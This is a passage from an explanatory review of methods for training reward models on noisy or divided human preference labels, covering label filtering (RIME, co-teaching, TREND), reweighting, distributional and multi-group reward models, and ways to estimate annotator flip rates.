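| Below 0.1% | Above 6.9 | Reverse |

A robotics reward model can easily reach the one-in-a-thousand threshold. It adds up rewards between −1 and 1 over the 50 steps of a clip, so an average difference of 0.14 per step is enough.

The moving threshold helped. With 30% of labels flipped, RIME scored 741 on Walker, while the best of five fixed thresholds scored 468. On Button-press, where a robot arm has to press a button, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and the best fixed threshold 65%. The best fixed value also differed between the tasks. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did worst on both, perhaps because it rejects any label to which the reward model assigns a probability below 61%. A still undecided reward model gives both choices about 50%, so this threshold would discard nearly all the labels the model needs to learn from.

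### The warm start

A filter needs a reward model that has already learned something. RIME builds on PEBBLE, an earlier method in which the agent explores before anyone labels its behaviour, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. PEBBLE doesn't use its reward model in this phase, so the model still has random weights when the labels arrive. RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward, so that it starts with some information about the environment and its first scores are consistent with what the agent has learned. RIME also keeps the network that estimates future reward, which PEBBLE resets.

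Cheng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and ran each version five times. Walker results are scores (RIME reaches 959 with error-free labels), and button-press results are success rates.

| Version | Walker, 10% flipped | Walker, 30% flipped | Button-press, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 26% |
| Both thresholds, no warm start | 688 | 457 | 65% |
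| Warm start and reversing | 886 | 492 | 35% |
| Warm start and dropping | 842 | 693 | 51% |
| Full RIME | 909 | 741 | 80% |

On Walker with 30% of labels flipped, the warm start alone added 52 points and the filter's thresholds alone added 26, but together they added 310. The warm start probably improved the filter's decisions, because if it had only smoothed the change from exploration to training, most of its benefit should have appeared without the filter.

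The filter needed less help on Button-press, which had 20,000 labels compared with 1,000 on Walker. On Walker with 500 labels, 10% of them flipped, filtering without a warm start did worse than no filtering. An untrained model discarding good labels could explain this, but the scores varied too much between runs to be sure.

### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with people. They recruited five students who knew nothing about robotics and told them only that a simulated one-legged robot should learn to do backflips. Each student trained one agent with RIME and another with PEBBLE, using 100 labels per agent. The program shuffled the two agents' clips together so the students didn't know which method they were labelling for. Labelling took about five minutes, or 20 including waiting time.

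Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

The students' errors were probably much milder than random flips at the same rate. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 100 labels with 40% random flips would be worth about four clean ones, which seems too few to teach a backflip. Most of the contradictions may have been between clips of similar quality, or the students may have had a reasonable idea of a backflip that differed from the experts' formula. The trial shows that RIME can learn from careless or untrained people, but not that it can cope with 40% uniform noise.

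Simulations suggest that collecting more labels often can't make up for the noise. RIME's score on Walker fell from 741 at a 30% flip rate to 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. With ten times as many labels, the score at 45% rose only to 313. Cheng and colleagues consider RIME to have failed at 45% on Walker and at 40% on a running task. Under the same rule, a 45% flip rate would require 100 times as many labels as clean data would, so a tenfold increase would not be enough even for a learner that used them perfectly.

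### The circularity objection

The main objection to filtering is that the model used to judge the labels was trained on them. If it has learned something false, it assigns a low probability to correct labels that contradict the error, and the filter discards the evidence that would have fixed the mistake.

Suppose 100 labels concern the same kind of pair, 80 of them are correct, and the reward model wrongly gives the better clip a 5% chance of being preferred. RIME would drop the 80 correct labels and keep the 20 wrong ones. If the model grew confident enough to put that chance below 0.1%, RIME would reverse the 80 correct labels, and all 100 would then support the mistake. Ordinary training would have corrected the mistake, because each of the 80 correct labels would produce a large gradient in the right direction.

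RIME's thresholds let it keep few labels that disagree with its model. On Button-press, the lower threshold settled at 0.711, which corresponds to a probability of 49%, so RIME dropped practically every such label. By the p < ε rule, a well-calibrated model should have kept labels to which it gave probabilities between 30% and 49% when 30% of labels were flipped. RIME re-sorts all its labels in every round, so a dropped label can return, but only if something other than that label changes the model's prediction.

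Filtering can do harm even when the model is mostly right. *A Survey of Dataset Refinement for Problems in Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) notes that small-loss selection favours easy examples and ignores many hard ones that would have improved the model's accuracy. In preference data, the hard examples could include pairs in which the correct answer looks worse. A correct label on such a pair may have as high a loss as a wrong label on an easy one. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that small-loss selection works poorly when the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap, as they do when one class is regularly mistaken for another.

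The small-loss argument also assumes that the general pattern in the labels is correct. If most annotators share an error, the careful annotators' labels will be the ones with high loss. Li and colleagues found that RIME often performs poorly with content-dependent noise and with errors on pairs where the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

A warm start only partly answers the objection. RIME's warm start teaches the reward model which states are unfamiliar, but gives it little information about which clip is better at walking or pressing a button. Another option is to train on all the labels before filtering any. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) does this with image classifiers, training them until they stop improving. The filter then uses a more capable model, but the model also has time to memorise wrong labels, so the method adds a form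 of dropout to limit this.

### Several models and a few demonstrations

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) compares a network that filters its own labels to students marking their own exams, who tend to miss their mistakes. The paper's method trains two networks side by side. Each picks the examples in a batch on which its loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. The networks start from different random weights and make different mistakes, so an error in one doesn't feed straight back into it.

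They tested this on handwritten digits. When they changed half the labels to random other digits, an ordinary network classified 66% of new digits correctly, a network that selected its own examples 90%, and co-teaching 91%. In a harder test, they changed 45% of the labels for each digit to one particular other digit. The ordinary network scored 57%, self-selection 81% and co-teaching 88%. Most of the gain over ordinary training came from selecting examples, and exchanging them between networks added more in the harder test.

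*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robotics with three reward models. The first selects labels for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each passes on the 60% of labels in a batch on which its loss is smallest. The models start from different weights and train on the data in different orders, which keeps them from becoming too similar.

On a hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the labels TREND selected were correct. Out of every 100 labels, it kept 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and discarded 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. If the remaining errors were random, those 60 labels would be about five times as useful as the original 100. The remaining errors are probably more harmful than random ones, because they are the wrong labels that fit another model's predictions. In the same task, three models that each selected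 their own labels did better than PEBBLE but worse than TREND.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The agent first learns to imitate them, and keeps imitating them while it trains on the learned reward. The demonstrations help indirectly, because a competent agent produces clips that are more informative to compare, and the imitation limits how far a bad reward can distort its behaviour. Huang and colleagues don't use the demonstrations to check labels or train the reward models.

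On Button-press with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely. The three-model filter alone succeeded about 40% of the time, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. PEBBLE with a demonstration had some success but stayed well below 90%, so imitating the demonstration can't explain the whole result.

TREND also worked on labels whose errors had not been added deliberately. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that can interpret images, compared clips of a robot opening a drawer and got 36.4% of the labels wrong. An agent trained directly on those labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with a demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. On two other tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND performed poorly too. When half the labels are wrong at random, the correct labels don't outnumber the wrong ones, so none of the three models has a majority pattern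 to learn.

Co-teaching and TREND both depend to some extent on the flip rate. Han and colleagues assume the rate is known and gradually raise the share of dropped examples to match it. Huang and colleagues find that TREND is robust to small changes in the share of labels it keeps, but they recommend matching that share to the estimated share of correct labels. They kept 60% of labels throughout, so at a 20% flip rate at least half of the 40% they discarded were correct.

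Using several models helps most with accidental mistakes. If the annotators share a bias, three networks trained on their labels can all learn it and then agree on the wrong labels.

### Filtering for language models

PORT, the token-by-token method by Zhu and colleagues, doesn't drop pairs but gives less weight to positions where the rejected token is suspiciously probable. It ranks the probability of every token in a batch from 0 to 1. If F_c and F_r are the ranks of the chosen and rejected answers' tokens at the same position, the weight for that position is

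1.5 · e^(−0.3(F_r − F_c)).

The weights range only from 1.1 to 2.0, so PORT never discards a token, and a wrong judgement does less harm than it would under RIME.

The ranks stand in for the flip probability multiplied by the size of the token's effect on the model, which would take a lot of computation to calculate directly. The correlation between the two was 0.45 across 8,752 tokens, so the ranks are a rough guide at best. PORT still did better than ordinary DPO in tests on Anthropic's dialogue data. As the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%, the share of safe answers fell from 56% to 53% with PORT and from 45% to 38% with DPO. Some of this advantage may come from the size of the weights rather than from finding bad tokens, because they average about 1.5, which has much the same effect as raising DPO's β by half.

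The circularity objection also appears in PORT's theory. Under uniform flips, Zhu and colleagues can guarantee an improvement only if the flip rate exceeds the average probability the model gives the wrong answer. That probability is 50% at the start of DPO training, so early reweighting removes more clean signal than noise. The condition holds later, when the model can separate most correct pairs. But by then it may also have begun to memorise wrong labels, so the best time to filter is after it has learned the general pattern but before it starts memorising errors.

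Language-model developers have a further option, which is to judge the labels with models that never trained on them. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including a committee of six public reward models. The committee rejects a label when more than half of its members score the rejected answer higher. Yeh and Li also tested a filter made of eight reward models trained on the dataset being cleaned. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model:

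| Dataset | No cleaning | Own models, drop | Committee, drop | Committee, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Using the committee to choose which labels to drop gave the best result on every dataset. Using models trained on the same data helped little, as the circularity objection predicts, even though Yeh and Li reported the best of four settings for how much to drop. The comparison may overstate the committee's advantage, however, because the final score also comes from a reward model, which could favour the same kinds of response as the committee.

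Reversing labels was riskier than dropping them, and on three of the four datasets it produced a worse model than leaving the labels alone. Dropping a correct label only loses a training example, while reversing it trains the model to prefer the worse answer. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so preferring either one teaches the model little. Some of the rejected labels were correct, but Yeh and Li couldn't measure how many because they had no trusted labels to compare against.

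## The case for treating disagreement as information

A filter such as Yeh and Li's committee of reward models improves the data when it drops an annotator's mistake, but loses a real preference when it drops the label of someone who wanted something different from most people. Noise corrections and regularisation also aim to recover one correct preference for each pair, so they cannot represent a second one.

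*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from human label variation, its term for legitimate disagreement. Clearer instructions and better training can reduce errors. Variation comes from ambiguous tasks and people's values, and the paper argues that researchers should preserve it for its own sake, whether or not it improves a model. By that standard, a method that gets better at predicting the majority's labels can still fail the people it is meant to serve.

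### Two firm groups and one weak preference

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone would make the same choice every time. A reward model trained on their pooled labels learns a 60% preference for A, which is a reward gap of 0.41. It would learn the same gap from a population in which everyone was nearly indifferent, although nobody in the first population is.

Training the policy can turn this weak preference into a near-certain choice. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. With the weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the two people in five who prefer B get it only 2% of the time.

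None of the earlier remedies helps the people who prefer B. A loss correction that attributes their votes to a 40% flip rate raises the estimated preference for A to 100%. If most models in a committee rank A higher, filtering by committee removes every vote for B. Label smoothing at 20% lowers the estimate to 56%, which is even further from what anyone thinks. Asking more people doesn't help either if the dataset keeps only the majority answer. The majority in a random group of 11 people favours A 75% of the time, so the population looks more united than it is.

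### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or a random lapse of judgement.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. To put numbers on it, suppose that 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units of benefit from the information, while the other 80% lose 1 unit. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is

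0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score that option 1.39 higher. A comparison records which option a person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also prove what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns instead. If every pair of options appears equally often and data is unlimited, the model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. This can overrule a majority. Add a third answer, C, to the example, and suppose that the 60% group ranks the answers A, B, C while the 40% group ranks them B, C, A:

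| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of people put A first. If A's supporters understood the rule, they could falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

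Some hidden context leaves the ranking unchanged. If people's judgements of each option vary independently around its average benefit, with the same bell-shaped spread for every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. A single reward model can handle that kind of variation, so the case against using one depends on how much real disagreement takes other forms.

### How much disagreement is a difference in taste

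In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of paired answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both answers in each of 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues called a pair divergent if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

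Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divergent pairs to work out why people disagreed. The most common cause was length and level of detail, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In around a fifth of each sample, the prompt had two reasonable interpretations. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, played a part in 14% and 24%. They conclude that individual taste and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements.

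However, their categories don't include annotator error. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, and two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so they could find a plausible cause even where someone had pressed the wrong key. The amount of disagreement also doesn't show whether the annotators' preferences really differ. If four annotators shared every preference and each independently made a mistake 10% of the time, they would still disagree on 34% of pairs.

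*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looks for misreading more directly. In its dataset, three people labelled each of about 20,000 online posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified the label. On 43% of the test posts where annotators disagreed, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. In 58% of the conflicting pairs of labels on those posts, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. The average overlap was about the same when labels matched (0.59) as when they conflicted (0.57).

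People who disagreed were therefore mostly looking at the same words, which suggests they drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. But someone can highlight the right words and still misread a sarcastic post. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to tell a different threshold from a mistake.

Keeping the divided labels did not make the classifiers more accurate. On posts that split the annotators, accuracy was 58% for a classifier trained on majority labels, 58% for one trained on the proportions of votes, and 55% for one with a separate output for each annotator. Accuracy meant agreement with the majority, so a model that learned the minority's view would have scored lower for it. However, the classifier with separate outputs was less confident when it was wrong on the hateful–offensive posts, with an average confidence of 50% compared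 with 71% for the majority-label classifier.

Forcing people to choose one answer can also make them appear to disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts at least two answers won majority approval, so a dataset that records only one winner would leave out other answers that most judges accepted.

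That percentage is weak evidence about cultural viewpoints, though. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more approved answers. The study does show that answers people didn't choose are often still acceptable, whereas a pairwise loss treats them as unacceptable.

### Predicting a range of rewards

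Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A 60% preference requires the fraction to be 0.25. The means could differ by 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or by 2.5 with a combined spread of 10, so this pair alone can't show whether the answers are divisive. Comparisons with other answers can help. A divisive answer loses some comparisons with poor answers and wins some against excellent ones. A second version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed set of reward values, so it can represent two separate camps.

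The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's dialogue data, where half the labels reflect which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They measured how much of the variation in rewards came from the answers themselves. In the bell-curve version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% for the two together. The lower combined share showed that the labels followed different standards, even though the reward model's input didn't include which standard applied.

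The estimated range also helped with jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The version with fixed reward values did so 32% of the time when it compared average rewards, but only 13% when it compared the bottom 1% of each answer's range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%. An answer that is good by one standard and terrible by the other has a high average but a very low bottom end.

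Random human error also widens the range, so a wide range can mean that annotators disagreed or that they were careless. The 53% figure illustrates this difficulty, because the bell-curve version gave it for the mixed data and the fixed-value version gave it for the harmlessness labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested the bell-curve version on MultiPref, which has labels from several annotators per pair. It picked the answer that annotators preferred only 53% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Its accuracy matched the ordinary model's after they trained it on ties and on the strength of each preference, and allowed a person's opinions of two similar answers to rise and fall together.

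Their version was also better at finding divisive pairs, but still not reliable enough to judge any single pair. Given one strongly divisive pair and one on which people agreed, it scored the divisive pair as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, the best model was one that predicted how people would spread their ratings over a five-point scale, and it was right 65% of the time. An ordinary model's reward gap did slightly worse than chance on both datasets.

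Developers could use such scores to find benchmark questions that shouldn't have a single winning answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge MultiPref pairs, it declared a winner in 74% of divergent pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. They also examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. For 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. The benchmark would therefore penalise a model designed to refuse whenever some users would object.

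### Several reward models

When a population has two standards, each could also have its own reward model. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for robotics. Four "experts" within one neural network each score a clip. A router sets each expert's weight based on the clip, and the final reward is the weighted average of the scores. A penalty stops the router from sending everything to one expert.

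The walking and running tasks used comparisons from 100 crowd workers. Agents trained on the mixture scored 84.3 on average, against 77.4 for the same design with one expert. The difference was negligible when the same number of comparisons came from only 10 of those workers. On robot-arm tasks, where the labels came from 10 people, the mixture succeeded 74.6% of the time and the single expert 73.4%. These results fit the idea that several experts are most useful when annotators apply many different criteria.

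But the router's input doesn't include who gave a label, so the mixture would still produce one gap of 0.41 for everyone on the 60/40 pair. The experts can instead learn that people reward one quality in some kinds of clip and a different quality in others. Some of the gain may also come from the extra parameters that come with using four experts rather than one.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does use annotator identities. Its method, PREC, first learns to represent robot movement from unlabelled clips, so label noise can't affect that stage. It then assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels, refits the reward models, and repeats. Each user also has a small influence on the other groups' models, which keeps a group with few members from overfitting. PREC then trains one policy for each group. In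 the 60/40 example, it could recover both firm preferences by using two groups.

The tests had 30 simulated users, who valued qualities such as stability and energy efficiency to different degrees. Each marked 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. Kim and colleagues measured users' average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30%, and a score that penalises inequality. Without noise, dividing users into three or five groups did better on all three measures than using one shared model or a separate model for each user. The shared model had to fit conflicting labels, and each separate model had too few. The advantage largely remained when errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

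All the users were programs, so these results don't show that real people fall into such groups. The developer also chooses the number of groups, and a minority too small to get its own group will be served by another group's reward model. Even so, PREC gives a person who consistently wants something different a different policy, whereas methods that estimate each annotator's accuracy about a shared truth would give that person a low or negative trust weight.

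### Answers without a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, challenge an assumption behind all these remedies, that an annotator's answer expresses a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Modelling such answers as diverse values would preserve something that was never there. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four categories:

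| Category | What the answer reflects | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands an answer | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Inattention, confusion or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
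| Genuine preference | A taste or value, possibly still unsettled | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

To test whether annotators are consistent, researchers can ask the same question again later, ask it in different words, reverse the order of the answers, or compare a person's views on related questions. These tests miss people who interpret the task differently but consistently. If one annotator thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means emotionally supportive, both will pass. To find these differences, researchers need to interview annotators or statistically compare how different groups respond.

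PRISM, the first of two datasets Ghafouri and colleagues used, contains ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as an unsettled but genuine preference. One annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

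These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of which topics people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the inconsistent ratings.

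In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so annotators generally found the second less harmful. A single researcher had judged the two requests equivalent, and some annotators may reasonably have disagreed.

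In their headline result, which also comes from PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. In their detailed analysis, however, 13.19 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could.

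This analysis also defines "inconsistent" in an unusual way. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of prompts. The measure doesn't use repeated or reworded questions. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about animal cruelty 100, while another gives the mild ones 40 and the graphic ones 100. The second annotator would tend to look less consistent and more lenient, but may have read more carefully. That could help explain why people with more variable ratings also gave lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these annotators would produce a better reward model.

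### A missing preference or a hard question

Inconsistency on a repeated question doesn't prove that a preference is missing. If a person chooses A with probability p each time, two of their answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If someone picks answer A with probability p each time they are asked, independently of their earlier choices, two of their choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% when p is 90%, 52% when p is 60%, and 50% when p is 50%, so someone who finds two answers almost equally good is nearly as inconsistent as someone who tosses a coin. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on.

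Increasing the difference between the answers can help separate people who find a question hard from people who have no opinion. Those who find it hard should become more consistent, while those with no opinion should keep choosing each answer about half the time. The greeting ratings look like non-attitudes because the question was easy. On a disputed moral question, the same swing might come from someone who cares a great deal and can see both sides.

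### Data that separate error from difference

Most preference datasets can't distinguish these cases because each person sees a pair only once. Repeat questions make it possible to compare a person's agreement with themselves to their agreement with other people. In all but the last row of this table, A wins between 58% and 60% of single labels:

| What lies behind the labels | Same person agrees when asked twice | Two different people agree |
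|---|---|---|
| Firm groups of 60% and 40% | 100% | 52% |
| The same groups, with 10% of labels flipped | 82% | 51% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| No preferences, only coin tosses | 50% | 50% |

A difference between the two columns is evidence that people hold different standards. This resolves the ambiguity that Sun and colleagues found in the Bradley–Terry formula, which fits stable personal biases and random judgement equally well. The repeats can be inexpensive. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project adds 500 labels and $250 to a $5,000 budget. Five hundred repeats would measure self-agreement to within about four percentage points, easily enough to tell 82% from 52%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, so that people don't remember their first answer.

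Rewording a request is a separate check from repeating it. A person who always reacts to the phrase "ignoring alarms" will answer consistently when the request is repeated, but will change their answer when it is reworded without that phrase. As the reactor prompts show, the two versions have to be equivalent, which is hard to guarantee.

Knowing who gave each label helps even when nobody answers the same question twice, because it connects a person's answers to different questions. Suppose two groups would answer every question in opposite ways and 20% of labels flip at random. If researchers know what each group would say, they can place a person in the right group 80% of the time from one label and 99% of the time from the majority of 11. Without identities, the same labels look like noise around a single preference. Identities and repeated questions would also help researchers tell whether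 the people who labelled the Adroit data, whose labels contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time, shared a stable criterion of their own.

Many datasets discard disagreement between annotators. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank note that major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several people's answers into one label. HelpSteer2 originally contained only average scores, and its makers had removed about 2,000 of the 12,000 pairs because annotators disagreed too much. They later released the individual ratings, which made the study by Zhang and colleagues possible. Xu and colleagues want other dataset makers to release individual ratings too, and to recruit annotators as survey researchers do, with quotas that reflect the population the model will serve.

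Even complete records don't show whether a consistent judgment reflects a value or a mistake. Annotators who always miss the same factual error will agree with themselves and with each other, just as people with a shared taste do. Finding their mistake requires a source outside the labels, such as an expert who checks the facts.

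## Whether the amount and pattern of noise can be learned from the labels

Loss correction needs a flip rate, and the main argument for regularisation is that nobody knows it. If researchers could work out the rate from the labels themselves, that argument would lose much of its force. For a single pair of answers, they can't. A recorded preference of 74% for answer A is compatible with all of these:

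| Flip rate | True preference for A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 26% | 100% |
| 80% | 10% |

Collecting more labels makes the 74% more precise but doesn't help determine which row is correct. In the last row, most people prefer B and most labels are reversed. Researchers usually exclude such cases by assuming a flip rate below one half. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) resolves the same ambiguity by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which treats the labels as correct.

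A wrong guess can be costly. Suppose the true flip rate is 20%. Assuming 10% gives a preference of 80% instead of 90%, so at β = 1 training multiplies the policy's odds of giving A rather than B by 4 instead of 9. Assuming 30% gives

(0.74 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.6) = 1.10,

or 110%. As with any assumed rate of 26% or more, the reward gap then grows without limit. The same guess turns a true preference of 60% into 65%, which does little harm. Guessing too high therefore damages the clearest comparisons first.

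### What can break the tie

Very clear pairs give an upper bound on a uniform flip rate. If no attentive person would choose response B over response A, every vote for B is an error, and the share of votes for B is the flip rate. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to classification research from 2015, which looked for examples whose true label was almost certain.

Researchers have to choose these pairs before they see the labels. At a 20% flip rate, ten labels on a perfectly clear pair have an 11% chance of all agreeing. Anyone who searched a large dataset for the most one-sided pairs would find many like this and conclude that labellers make no mistakes. Researchers can more safely plant obvious comparisons, such as a correct answer against gibberish. Four hundred labels on such pairs would measure a 20% flip rate to within about four percentage points. However,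 this method detects slips and inattention, and the result applies to harder pairs only if the noise is uniform.

The shape of the choice curve is another clue, because Bradley–Terry reward gaps have to add up across pairs. Suppose the records show A beating B 74% of the time, B beating C 74% of the time, and A beating C 79.3% of the time. Correcting them at different flip rates gives these reward gaps:

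| Assumed flip rate | A over B plus B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 20.5% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Only a 20% flip rate makes the score gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to the gap between A and C. But a 15% flip rate would predict that A beats C 82.6% of the time rather than 79.3%, and detecting that difference takes roughly 650 labels on each pair. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the reward model has to combine evidence from many similar pairs.

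The result also depends on the assumed curve. The records could look exactly the same if nobody made errors but people's chance of choosing the better option levelled off at 80%, however large the gap. The apparent 20% flip rate would then describe how people choose rather than how often they make errors. Smaller changes to the curve matter less. For example, replacing the logistic curve with one based on the bell curve moves the estimate only to 20.5%.

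Repeated labels help if the same person gives them. Asking more people about the pair only measures the 74% more precisely, and two different people agree 62% of the time under every explanation. But if each person has a firm preference and makes independent slips, their agreement with themselves depends on the flip rate:

| Flip rate | True preference for A | Same person agrees when asked again |
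|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% |
| 20% | 90% | 68% |
| 26% | 100% | 62% |

If people instead choose afresh with the same odds each time, self-agreement is 62% in every row, and asking them again gives no information about the flip rate. Some classification methods treat similar examples as repeats and assume they share one correct label. For this pair, that assumption would give a flip rate of 26%, because it counts every vote for B as an error.

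Clean labels can separate preference from error more directly, though simply counting mismatches gives too high a rate. In the example with a 90% preference and 20% flips, a careful expert who judges the pair afresh will contradict the recorded label 31% of the time, because careful people also differ. Two such experts contradict each other 18% of the time. If m is the rate at which experts contradict the recorded labels and d is the rate at which they contradict each other, a uniform flip rate is

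ε = (m − d) / (1 − 2d) = (0.308 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.2.

An audit of 256 pairs would leave m uncertain by about six percentage points and the flip rate by about nine, even if d were known exactly.

"Clean" labels can also contain errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a clean set of 256 pairs of summaries, built to test a method that requires such a set. Three language models judged each pair, and the researchers reversed a label only if all three models judged it wrong. If each model were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, this procedure would correct only 51% of the wrong labels. A set that began with 20% wrong labels would still have about 10%. If the models shared a bias, the procedure could also reverse correct labels.

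### Why tuning on noisy labels may not be enough

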